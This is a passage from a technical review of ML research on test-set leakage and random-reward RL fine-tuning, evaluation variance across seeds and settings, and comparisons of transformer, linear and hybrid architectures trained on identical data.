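Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2% and 1%. Given only 40% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 39.2% of the time. A model cannot work out the missing text of a question from general mathematical skill, so this is very strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

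The test is less reliable when the prompt includes most of the question. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7%, probably because the last few words of a competition problem are often predictable.

To see whether random rewards help on questions that cannot have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, their fractions, squares and cubes. They call the resulting test RandomCalculation. The answers often have many decimal places, and a grader that accepted only exact matches would almost never give a reward. They therefore used a graded reward for a model's answer x when the correct answer is y:

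r = 1 − 0.5·min(|x − y|, 1) − 0.5·min(|x − y| / |y|, 1)

The researchers add a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model gives 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004, or about 0.80.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. When they inverted the reward, performance collapsed.

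Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Leakage is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not rule out mathematical ability, because RandomCalculation is not only newer than MATH-500 but also a different kind of test. It consists of long sums with awkward decimals, and Qwen was much less certain of its tokens on the ten-step problems. According to Wu and colleagues' account of clipping, random rewards should have little effect on tokens of middling probability, whether or not the problems have leaked. A better control would use new problems that resemble those in MATH-500 and that Qwen already solves about as often.

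### Prior skill without leaked questions

A separate team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argues that what matters is how good the model already is at the task, which they call model-task alignment. They measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

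where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose two of ten attempts are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.2, but pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A model with a low score and a high pass@k can do the task but doesn't do it reliably, which leaves training something to draw out.

The researchers needed tasks that a model could do fairly well without having seen the questions. They chose two parts of KOR-Bench, a collection of puzzles designed to depend as little as possible on outside knowledge. Operation uses newly defined mathematical operations, and Counterfactual uses invented premises. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could complete any of the shortened Operation questions. For the logic tests, they trained the models on SynLogic, a set of computer-generated puzzles, so none of the training problems came from KOR-Bench.

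| Model | Test | Before (%) | Correct rewards (%) | Random rewards (%) | Rewards for wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
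| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Counterfactual | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The Operation results are hard to explain by leakage. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26 points and Llama's by 9, even though they lowered Llama's score on MATH-500. Some of Qwen's gain probably came from learning the answer format, since rewarding format alone added 10 points.

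The other rows fit the hypothesis less well. Llama was already near the top on Counterfactual and its score barely changed, and rewarding wrong answers made both models worse on that task. Random rewards also added almost 9 points to Qwen's score on SynLogic, where the researchers classify Qwen as having little prior skill.

Other shortcuts followed a similar pattern. Training Qwen on one selected problem raised its MATH-500 score to 65.2%, close to the 71.0% it reached with the full training set, but training it on one logic puzzle did not improve its SynLogic score. Rewarding Llama for majority answers on the test's own questions, the method behind the majority-vote form of equal practice, raised its score on Operation from 60.4% to 83.6% but left its SynLogic score unchanged. A matched pair built with any of these shortcuts mostly measures what the base model could nearly do already.

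### Looking inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, January 2026) looked for memorized answers in the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with wrong rewards, the model's perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell while its perplexity on the full text rose, meaning it became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting ordinary wording. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both.

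A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. To find where in the stack this happens, the researchers copied the outputs of individual layers from one version of the model into another and checked which ones carried the correct answer. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt the model's internal state to it.

To test this, they restored the base model's weights in part of layers 18 to 20. On a set of MATH-500 questions they considered leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. The base model scored 78% on the same set, so the change removed 12 of the 20 points gained in training. It had little effect on questions the model could answer both before and after training, and none on LiveMathBench.

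They also built a detector that dampens 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever a question looks memorized. On 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got right only after training, the detector fired 79 times and 19 answers became wrong. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

This is good evidence that memory contributes to the MATH-500 gains, but the model still gave 109 of the 128 answers. The researchers explain this by saying that stored answers are spread over other layers too. Many of those answers may also never have come from memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but that would also happen if training had taught the model to reason better or to format its answers properly. They treat MinervaMath as contaminated on this basis, yet in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath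 questions when given the first 60% of each, about the same as Llama.

### What would decide between the explanations

Leakage explains why Qwen can recite MATH-500, why weakening a few layers hurts its performance there but not on new tests, and why random rewards do so little for Llama on mathematics. It does not explain the gains on Operation, which prior skill does. Prior skill can also account for the MATH-500 results, because a memorized answer raises pass@k too, but this breadth makes it harder to refute. Clipping is compatible with both explanations, since it concerns how random rewards strengthen likely behaviour, not where that behaviour came from.

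Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that leakage alone does not explain the gains from random rewards. They used computer-generated word problems and OLMo-2-7B, a model whose training stages are public. At the end of ordinary pre-training, random rewards raised the model's accuracy by only 4.3 points on average. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the average gain was 26.8 points, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%.

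In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problem in each training prompt with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also replaced the instruction with random tokens, no run got above 23%. The prompts contained no questions whose answers the model could recall, so the training must have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematics. Mao and colleagues accept that this might be fairly superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing tokens.

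The researchers also tested whether the quality of a model's attempts explains the gains, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes. They saved a set of attempts from each of two checkpoints, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set. On the later checkpoint's attempts, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On the earlier checkpoint's attempts, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 points respectively. Both checkpoints trained on the same number of wrong attempts rewarded by chance in each set, so the difference between their gains must come from what each had already learned.

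None of this rules out a large role for memory in Qwen's MATH-500 scores. To measure it, researchers could take an open-data model, insert half of a test into its mid-training data, and then train it with random rewards. The other half of the test would show how much the model gains without leakage:

contribution of memory = gain on inserted questions − gain on left-out questions

If the two gains were equal, prior skill would explain both. If performance improved only on the inserted questions, leakage would explain the gain. The studies above did not run this experiment but used other methods to address the question.

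The dispute over whether leaked questions or prior skill explains the gain from fine-tuning matters less for comparing models than it might seem. Both come from the base model's training data, so either way the gain depends on a corpus that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Gains from seeds and settings

A matched pair can also show a gain by chance when fine-tuning has added little or nothing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, which control the randomness in how a model picks its tokens. Scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, varied by up to 15 points.

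Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as they did for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The best of ten runs will then average about 7 points above the mean. A researcher who compared a fine-tuned model's best run with a single run of the base model would, on average, report a gain of about 7 points even if fine-tuning had no effect.

Scores also depend on the test settings. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on a different computing cluster changed them by up to 8. Short limits on answer length also lowered scores.

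Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, with settings tuned for each model, and averaged ten runs on the AIME tests and three on MATH-500. The table shows results for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three versions that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning, and Qwen's own fine-tuned version.

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
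|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Reinforcement learning clearly raised scores on MATH-500. LIMR and Oat-Zero also gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024, but nothing on AIME 2025, which Qwen cannot have seen. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Leaked AIME 2024 questions would produce the same pattern, but AIME 2025 was also harder for the base model, so a real but modest improvement could more easily go unnoticed. One exception was Open Reasoner Zero, a version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. Models fine-tuned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning also kept most of their gains on the newer test, much as the distilled models kept their lead after equal practice.

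Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Shao and colleagues' model from 49.4% to 70.8%, which is only 6.5 points above the retested base model's 64.3%. The 70.8% and 64.3% come from different set-ups and are not strictly comparable, but much of the 21-point gain could be the model recovering from a prompt that lowered its starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, supports this reading. In that paper, adding an irrelevant piece of text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized ones.

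The same problem affects *Mirage or Method?*, where Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.8% on MATH-500 and reached 57.5% with random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for that base model without fine-tuning. They did not retest it on the Operation puzzles, so part of the 26-point gain there could also be recovery of ability the base model already had.

### Controlling both stages

Matched pairs from one base model cannot show how the gain from fine-tuning depends on the pretraining corpus. Researchers need at least two base models with known differences in their data, and must fine-tune them in the same way. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens, using the same architecture, which combines attention and Mamba layers.

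The researchers trained the baseline model only on a general corpus, which included some mathematics and code. For the other three models, 20% of the training text was questions with worked answers. One model had a large and varied collection, one had a small collection of long, carefully selected solutions, and one had both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small collection.

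| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average after pre-training (%) | Average after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The averages fall from the first column to the second because the second uses a different and much harder set of tests. Models can be compared fairly within each column. Adding the small collection to the large one made no difference to the base model, but after fine-tuning, the model trained on both led by 4 points, an advantage that testing only the base models would have missed.

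Akter and colleagues also doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average rose to 34.0%, still below the other three models. After reinforcement learning, the model with both collections averaged 56.7% and the baseline 37.9%. On AIME 2024 they scored 45.2% and 12.3%. The two models had the same architecture and fine-tuning, so an outsider who did not know about the pre-training data could not have explained the gap.

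Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot fully replace reasoning data in pre-training. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the amounts of reasoning data were very unequal. The three models' pre-training included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning text, while fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples. To match that, the examples would have to average more than 40,000 tokens, but the training set-up allowed at most about 32,000. Even after the fine-tuning was doubled, the average would have to exceed 20,000. The baseline may have failed to catch up because it trained on less reasoning data. The early data were also in question-and-answer form, so some of the advantage could come from familiarity with the task.

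Other researchers have changed only the mid-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) tested whether more mid-training could make Llama a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which had worked less well on it than on Qwen. The first stage steadily improved the model's mathematics. In the second, the researchers lowered the learning rate and trained separate branches of the model on different data, so that each developed its own style of reasoning. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work had found that mid-training Llama on high-quality mathematics improved it substantially, both as a base model and after reinforcement learning. This makes it unlikely that Llama's architecture held it back.

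Mao and colleagues followed the same interaction through a training run. After 34 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2-7B gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, even with correct rewards. By the end of ordinary pre-training, it still solved only 2.5% of the word problems, but correct rewards now added 79.5 points on average. Large gains from random rewards appeared only in mid-training. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

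The timing also depended on the task and the model. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards could bring OLMo-2-7B to 97.5% on a test of looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on the word problems. OLMo-3-7B began to benefit strongly from random rewards later in mid-training than OLMo-2-7B did, and SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, did not benefit strongly at any checkpoint tested. A matched pair from any one of these checkpoints would accurately measure the gain there but would be a poor predictor of the gain at the next checkpoint. Many developers of closed models do not release the base model, so outsiders cannot form the pair.

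## Comparing architectures trained on the same data

Researchers who cannot inspect a developer's corpus can train their own models. In a same-data comparison, they train two or more architectures from scratch on an identical corpus, so hidden data cannot explain a difference in scores. In the earlier equation, S = a + b·A + c·D + e, the models have the same D, so subtracting one score from another leaves the effect of architecture, b, plus chance.

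A same-data comparison measures the effect of architecture for one corpus. That effect may depend on the corpus, as the gain from fine-tuning does, so researchers have to repeat the comparison on other corpora to find out how far the result extends.

### What else has to match

Researchers also try to match the tokenizer, the order of the text, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. They tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, since a rate that suits one may work poorly for another. Even then, two runs of the same architecture give different scores, because training starts from random parameters. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, reports on models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Changing the random seed moved their scores by up to 4 points on a standard test and up to 9 on a test of retrieving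 details from documents.

Suppose a researcher trains each of two architectures three times, and each architecture's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the mean scores is 2·√(2/3), or about 1.6 points. With so few runs, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the researcher could easily miss a real 3-point advantage.

### How training loss converts to test loss

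In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained transformers with the Llama architecture (417 million parameters) and Mamba models (420 million), and added some published models. Their three corpora were FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text) and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material.

They asked how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on test questions, which they measured from the probability the model gives the correct answer. The two losses followed a shifted power law:

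L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on ordinary text and L_y is the loss on the test. E_x and E_y are the lowest values these losses could reach for a model trained on that corpus. The researchers fit K and κ to the data. K sets the steepness of the curve, and κ sets its bend. If E_x is 2, E_y is 3, K is 1.5 and κ is 1, a model with a loss of 3 on ordinary text has a test loss of 4.5. If its loss on ordinary text falls to 2.5, its test loss falls to 3.75.

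Checkpoints from one training recipe lie along one curve. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, while replacing Llama with Mamba barely moved it. The tokenizer had a minor effect, and model size had almost none. The table gives the average loss on five tests after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training corpus | Llama, 417 million parameters | Mamba, 421 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
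| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the corpus altered the test loss by up to 0.87, while changing the architecture altered it by at most 0.16. The 0.16 difference may still be real, because the two FineWeb-Edu models had the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, and a slightly smaller pair differed by 0.18 in the same direction.

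This result concerns how training loss converts to test loss, not how fast training loss falls. If Mamba needed half as much text as Llama to reach a given loss, the two would still lie on the same curve, although Mamba would be far more efficient to train. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to choose an architecture for its efficiency.

Another limitation is that the tests cover common sense, school science and general knowledge, but none is a dedicated test of logic. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet the power law fitted their losses on it just as well, so a good fit does not mean that a model can answer the questions. The models were also tiny by current standards and trained on at most about 8 billion tokens.

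### Similar predictions, word by word

Architectures trained on the same text also make similar predictions about individual words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models of 130 to 169 million parameters with three architectures: a transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). They used six seeds for each architecture and trained all the models on the same sequences in the same order. They recorded the probability each model assigned to about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training data.

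From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 across both architectures and seeds. In all three architectures, predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. Across these and other models with up to 12 billion parameters, three simple measures (word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences, and similarity in meaning between a word and its context) explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities.

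But predicting most words in ordinary sentences takes little reasoning, so two models could agree closely on nearly all of them and still differ on the few that depend on several logical steps.

### A synthetic test of reasoning depth

Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* tests such steps directly by training small models on artificial puzzles. In a task called Depo, a list of arrows links every item to one other item, so that together they form a loop. The arrows appear in random order, for example

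Dan → Eve, Ann → Ben, Eve → Ann, Ben → Dan

A query asks for the item a certain number of steps, or hops, after a given one. Three hops from Ann lead to Ben, then Dan, then Eve, so the answer is Eve. The model must answer immediately, without writing down the steps. The real puzzles use meaningless names and up to 375 items. Training includes queries of every depth up to 8 or 16 hops, so a model can learn the easy ones first.

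Allen-Zhu compared transformers with three "linear" models: Mamba2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. These models use a fixed-size memory, like that of a state-space model, so their computation grows only linearly with the length of the text.

An initial comparison was unfair because Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet include a small component that the transformer lacked. This component mixes each token's information with that of the few tokens before it. Removing the component from Mamba2 lowered the model's performance to that of basic gated linear attention. One part of an architecture can therefore confound a conclusion about another, even when the training data are identical.

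To correct for this, Allen-Zhu gave every architecture an expanded version of the component, called Canon layers. A Canon layer combines the internal state h of the current token with those of the three before it:

h′(t) = w₀·h(t) + w₁·h(t−1) + w₂·h(t−2) + w₃·h(t−3)

Each coordinate of h has its own set of learned weights w. With these layers, transformers handled 8 hops on one version of Depo and 16 on a harder one, while the linear models managed about 4 on both.

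Allen-Zhu attributes the linear models' failures to small errors in storing and retrieving the arrows, which accumulate. If each hop is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, four hops succeed 81% of the time and sixteen only 44%. The models did not run out of memory, since one version of the puzzle contains less than 1,700 bits and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers.

The linear models did better on other skills. They stored about 40% more factual knowledge per parameter, and Gated DeltaNet at least matched the transformers on a test that required following many dependencies at once.

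Current models write down their steps, which turns a question with many hops into a series of single lookups. Allen-Zhu nevertheless excluded written steps on purpose, arguing that a model that can take four steps internally gets further with each step it writes. Written steps also may not be enough for every architecture. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained a transformer and a Mamba model of equal size on a synthetic comparison task, with and without worked steps. The transformer generalized to problems unlike those in training, especially with worked steps, and Mamba failed on them entirely. This result comes from a single artificial task, though.

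### The same architectures at 8 billion parameters

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* repeats the comparison on real text. It covers 64 training runs of models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, nearly all on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered and partly rewritten web corpus. One run of the largest model size costs roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu tried two or three learning rates for each model instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter models with Canon layers.

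| Architecture | 13 standard tests (%) | 12 reading and retrieval scores (%) | BabiLong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 67.7 | 64.8 | 55.3 |
| Mamba2 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| Gated linear attention | 68.0 | 61.7 | 42.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.2 | 62.1 | 44.8 |

All four architectures score within a point of one another on the standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The transformer leads by more than 10 points on BabiLong, where models answer questions about facts hidden in irrelevant text.

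In a simpler test that isolates the difference, the prompt gives five people's birth years and asks for one of them. With no other text in the prompt, every model was right at least 99% of the time. When Allen-Zhu mixed 2,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the list, the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%, but the best linear model of that size fell to 68%. If anything, the design favoured the linear models, because they took more training steps on the same number of tokens.

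A two-hop version gives three people's birth years, then says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Almost every model scored within 5 points of that, even though the question takes only about 100 tokens. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text.

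Architectures can differ in how readily they learn a skill, but their scores cannot show the difference if none of them has learned it. This is why ordinary pre-training hid the gap in multi-hop reasoning that Depo had revealed. Allen-Zhu suggests that the web text contained too few examples of such reasoning, whereas every Depo puzzle is one. Equal scores near chance are therefore no evidence that the architectures learn multi-hop reasoning equally readily. They are also weak evidence of an architecture's limits, since frontier models, which train on far more text and many more worked solutions, solve much harder problems.

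Results on standard tests are consistent with the finding in *LLMs on the Line* that data matter more than architecture. In earlier runs by Nvidia, models with 8 billion parameters averaged 60.1% on ten tests when trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, and 53.2% when trained on as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, adding Canon layers to a transformer raised its score on the same tests by about 1 point.

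### Transformers and hybrids

Many developers now combine attention with linear layers, as AI21 Labs did in Jamba. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared such a hybrid with a transformer, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid was more accurate on all 12 standard language tasks. On MMLU, however, it was behind until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so a comparison at 1 trillion would have ranked the transformer higher.

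Smaller experiments are more common. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares several mixtures of linear and attention layers trained on FineWeb-Edu. Its largest models have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. At that scale, Allen-Zhu found most differences between architectures too small to distinguish from chance.

The largest closely matched comparison so far is between two models from AI2. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took the design of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, and it reached the transformer's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens. The table compares the two models before and after mid-training. Of its benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, is the closest to a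 reasoning test.

| Test | Transformer before (%) | Hybrid before (%) | Transformer after (%) | Hybrid after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |

The hybrid was ahead on three of the five before mid-training and on all five afterwards. But mid-training raised the transformer's mathematics score by 36.5 points, about ten times the gain from the hybrid design. An outsider who compared a hybrid with a transformer would therefore learn little about the effect of architecture if only one of them had been through mid-training.

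The scores after mid-training are less reliable for judging the architecture because the hybrid used a slightly different mid-training mixture, twice the batch size, and an average of two runs' parameters. The comparison before mid-training is cleaner, but it uses only one run of each model, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be partly chance.

The headline scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, were 85.0% for the hybrid and 70.9% for the transformer at 64,000 tokens. Part of that gap arose because the developers had extended the two models to long texts by different methods. With the same method as the transformer, the hybrid scored 76.9%.

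Merrill and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect hybrids to have an advantage. Their argument can be illustrated with a program that gives five variables, a to e, different values, swaps the values of a and c, and then makes thousands more swaps among the five. Finding the final value of a requires applying the swaps in order. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for programs of every length, but suitable recurrent layers can. If the program then uses a to look up an entry in a long list, the task also needs attention, and only a hybrid can express the whole task. In small trained models, accuracy followed this pattern.

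The linear models were weaker on Depo, but that task makes different demands. Each hop in Depo requires finding an arrow somewhere in a long list, which suits attention, while each swap changes a handful of values that fit easily in a running memory. "Reasoning depth" evidently covers more than one ability, and an architecture can be good at one and poor at another.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found a similar split in ordinary text. For every token in a collection of prose, code and web pages, they calculated

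Δ = loss of the transformer − loss of the hybrid

A positive Δ means that the hybrid gave the correct token a higher probability. Δ averaged 0.038 for content words such as nouns and verbs, or a probability about 4% higher, and 0.024 for function words such as "of" and "the". Δ was almost zero where the text repeated an earlier phrase. In artificial prompts, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing a bracket opened earlier.

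The average loss does not show these differences between kinds of token. The two finished models also differed in mid-training, which could explain some of the small overall gap. It is harder to see why a slightly different data mixture would help with nouns but not with closing brackets.

### What open training data make possible

Few outsiders could afford to train Olmo Hybrid, but they can work with it because AI2 publishes the training text, code and checkpoints of its Olmo models. The Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, also have saved checkpoints, and the smaller ones come in versions trained with ten different seeds.

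When the training text is available, researchers can search it. Michaelov and colleagues used infini-gram, a tool that counts how often any phrase occurs in a corpus. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list. A program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps each for a trillion positions. The number of entries from first to last is the count. Michaelov and colleagues used these counts to calculate phrase frequencies and to remove test sentences that appeared in any of their models' training data.

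The same kind of index can trace a model's output to its training text. AI2's OLMoTrace tool takes an answer from an Olmo model, finds long passages that also occur word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. If the model correctly explained why some of the violinists need not be left-handed, a researcher could check whether the explanation came from a logic textbook.

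A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, because a common phrase may occur in thousands of places. An exact search also misses paraphrases, such as the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so the reasoning may not be new even when no match is found. Researchers can get stronger evidence by returning to a checkpoint and continuing training with a document added or removed, as in the experiments with inserted test questions. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model or one that has only open weights.

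### From small experiments to frontier models

Same-data comparisons are useful for understanding frontier models only if their results hold at a much larger scale. The best evidence on how rankings change with scale comes from the reverse experiment, which keeps the architecture fixed and changes the data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination. The corpora differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication.

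They then tested how often the better of two corpora for a small model is also the better one for a large model. The order at 150 million parameters matched the order at 1 billion about 80% of the time. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Predictions from trends fitted across several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

Reliability also depended on the test. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a tiny fraction of the computation, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of the full-sized runs did. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made several tests more predictable, including two programming tests.

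An error rate of one in five is fairly high for a sevenfold increase in size, and the increase from 8 billion parameters to a frontier model is probably more than sevenfold. Rankings of architectures may carry over to larger models better or worse than rankings of corpora, and the evidence so far is mixed. In Allen-Zhu's runs, Canon layers reduced the training tokens that transformers needed to reach a given MMLU score by 25% at 1.3 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion and 28% at 8 billion, with no sign of a decline. For gated linear attention, the reduction fell from 62% to 40% to 24% across the same sizes.

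Linear models have been weak at retrieval in tests of models ranging from under 100 million parameters to 8 billion, which makes this one of the more dependable findings. On short texts, the weakness shrank as models grew. With 500 tokens of background, the weakest linear model scored 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters, while all the linear models scored at least 94.9% at 8 billion. The finding may not apply to hybrids, because they keep some attention layers.

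Frontier models differ from these experimental models in other ways too. The main comparisons here used base models or models trained only on puzzles, and later reinforcement learning could widen or close a gap between architectures. They also used dense models, whereas many large models are mixtures of experts. Allen-Zhu ran one same-data test of that design, using artificial biographies that each appeared 100 times in training. A transformer with 32 experts could acquire as little as a tenth of the knowledge that a dense one did, and adding Canon layers recovered at least half of the loss. That test measured memory for facts, so it doesn't show whether a mixture of experts reasons better or worse than a dense model trained on the same text.

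## Statistical comparisons across many published models

Thousands of published models have scores on the same public tests, and researchers can use regression to relate those scores to what developers disclose about each model. This is much cheaper than training several architectures on the same text, and it covers much larger models than most researchers could train. However, nobody assigned the data or architectures at random, so regression can show which features are associated with high scores, but not which ones cause them.

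### Predicting scores from size, design and data

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its number of parameters and training tokens, and the researchers wanted to know how much other information improves the prediction. They used papers and configuration files to record design details, such as the type of attention, and the percentages of training text that came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

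For each test, they fitted a large set of small decision trees. One tree might check whether a model has more than 7 billion parameters, then whether code makes up more than 20% of its training text, and adjust the predicted score accordingly. The sum over all the trees is the prediction. The researchers started with parameters and tokens, then repeatedly added whichever feature reduced the error most. To measure the error, they split the models into three groups, fitted the trees on two and predicted the scores of the third:

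error = (1/N) · Σ |actual score − predicted score|

| Test | Subject | Error with size and tokens only | Error with added features | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 4.74 | 4.60 | 3 |
| MathQA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3 |
| ANLI | Whether one text follows from another | 6.18 | 5.86 | 5 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14 |
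| Lambada | Last word of a passage | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28 |

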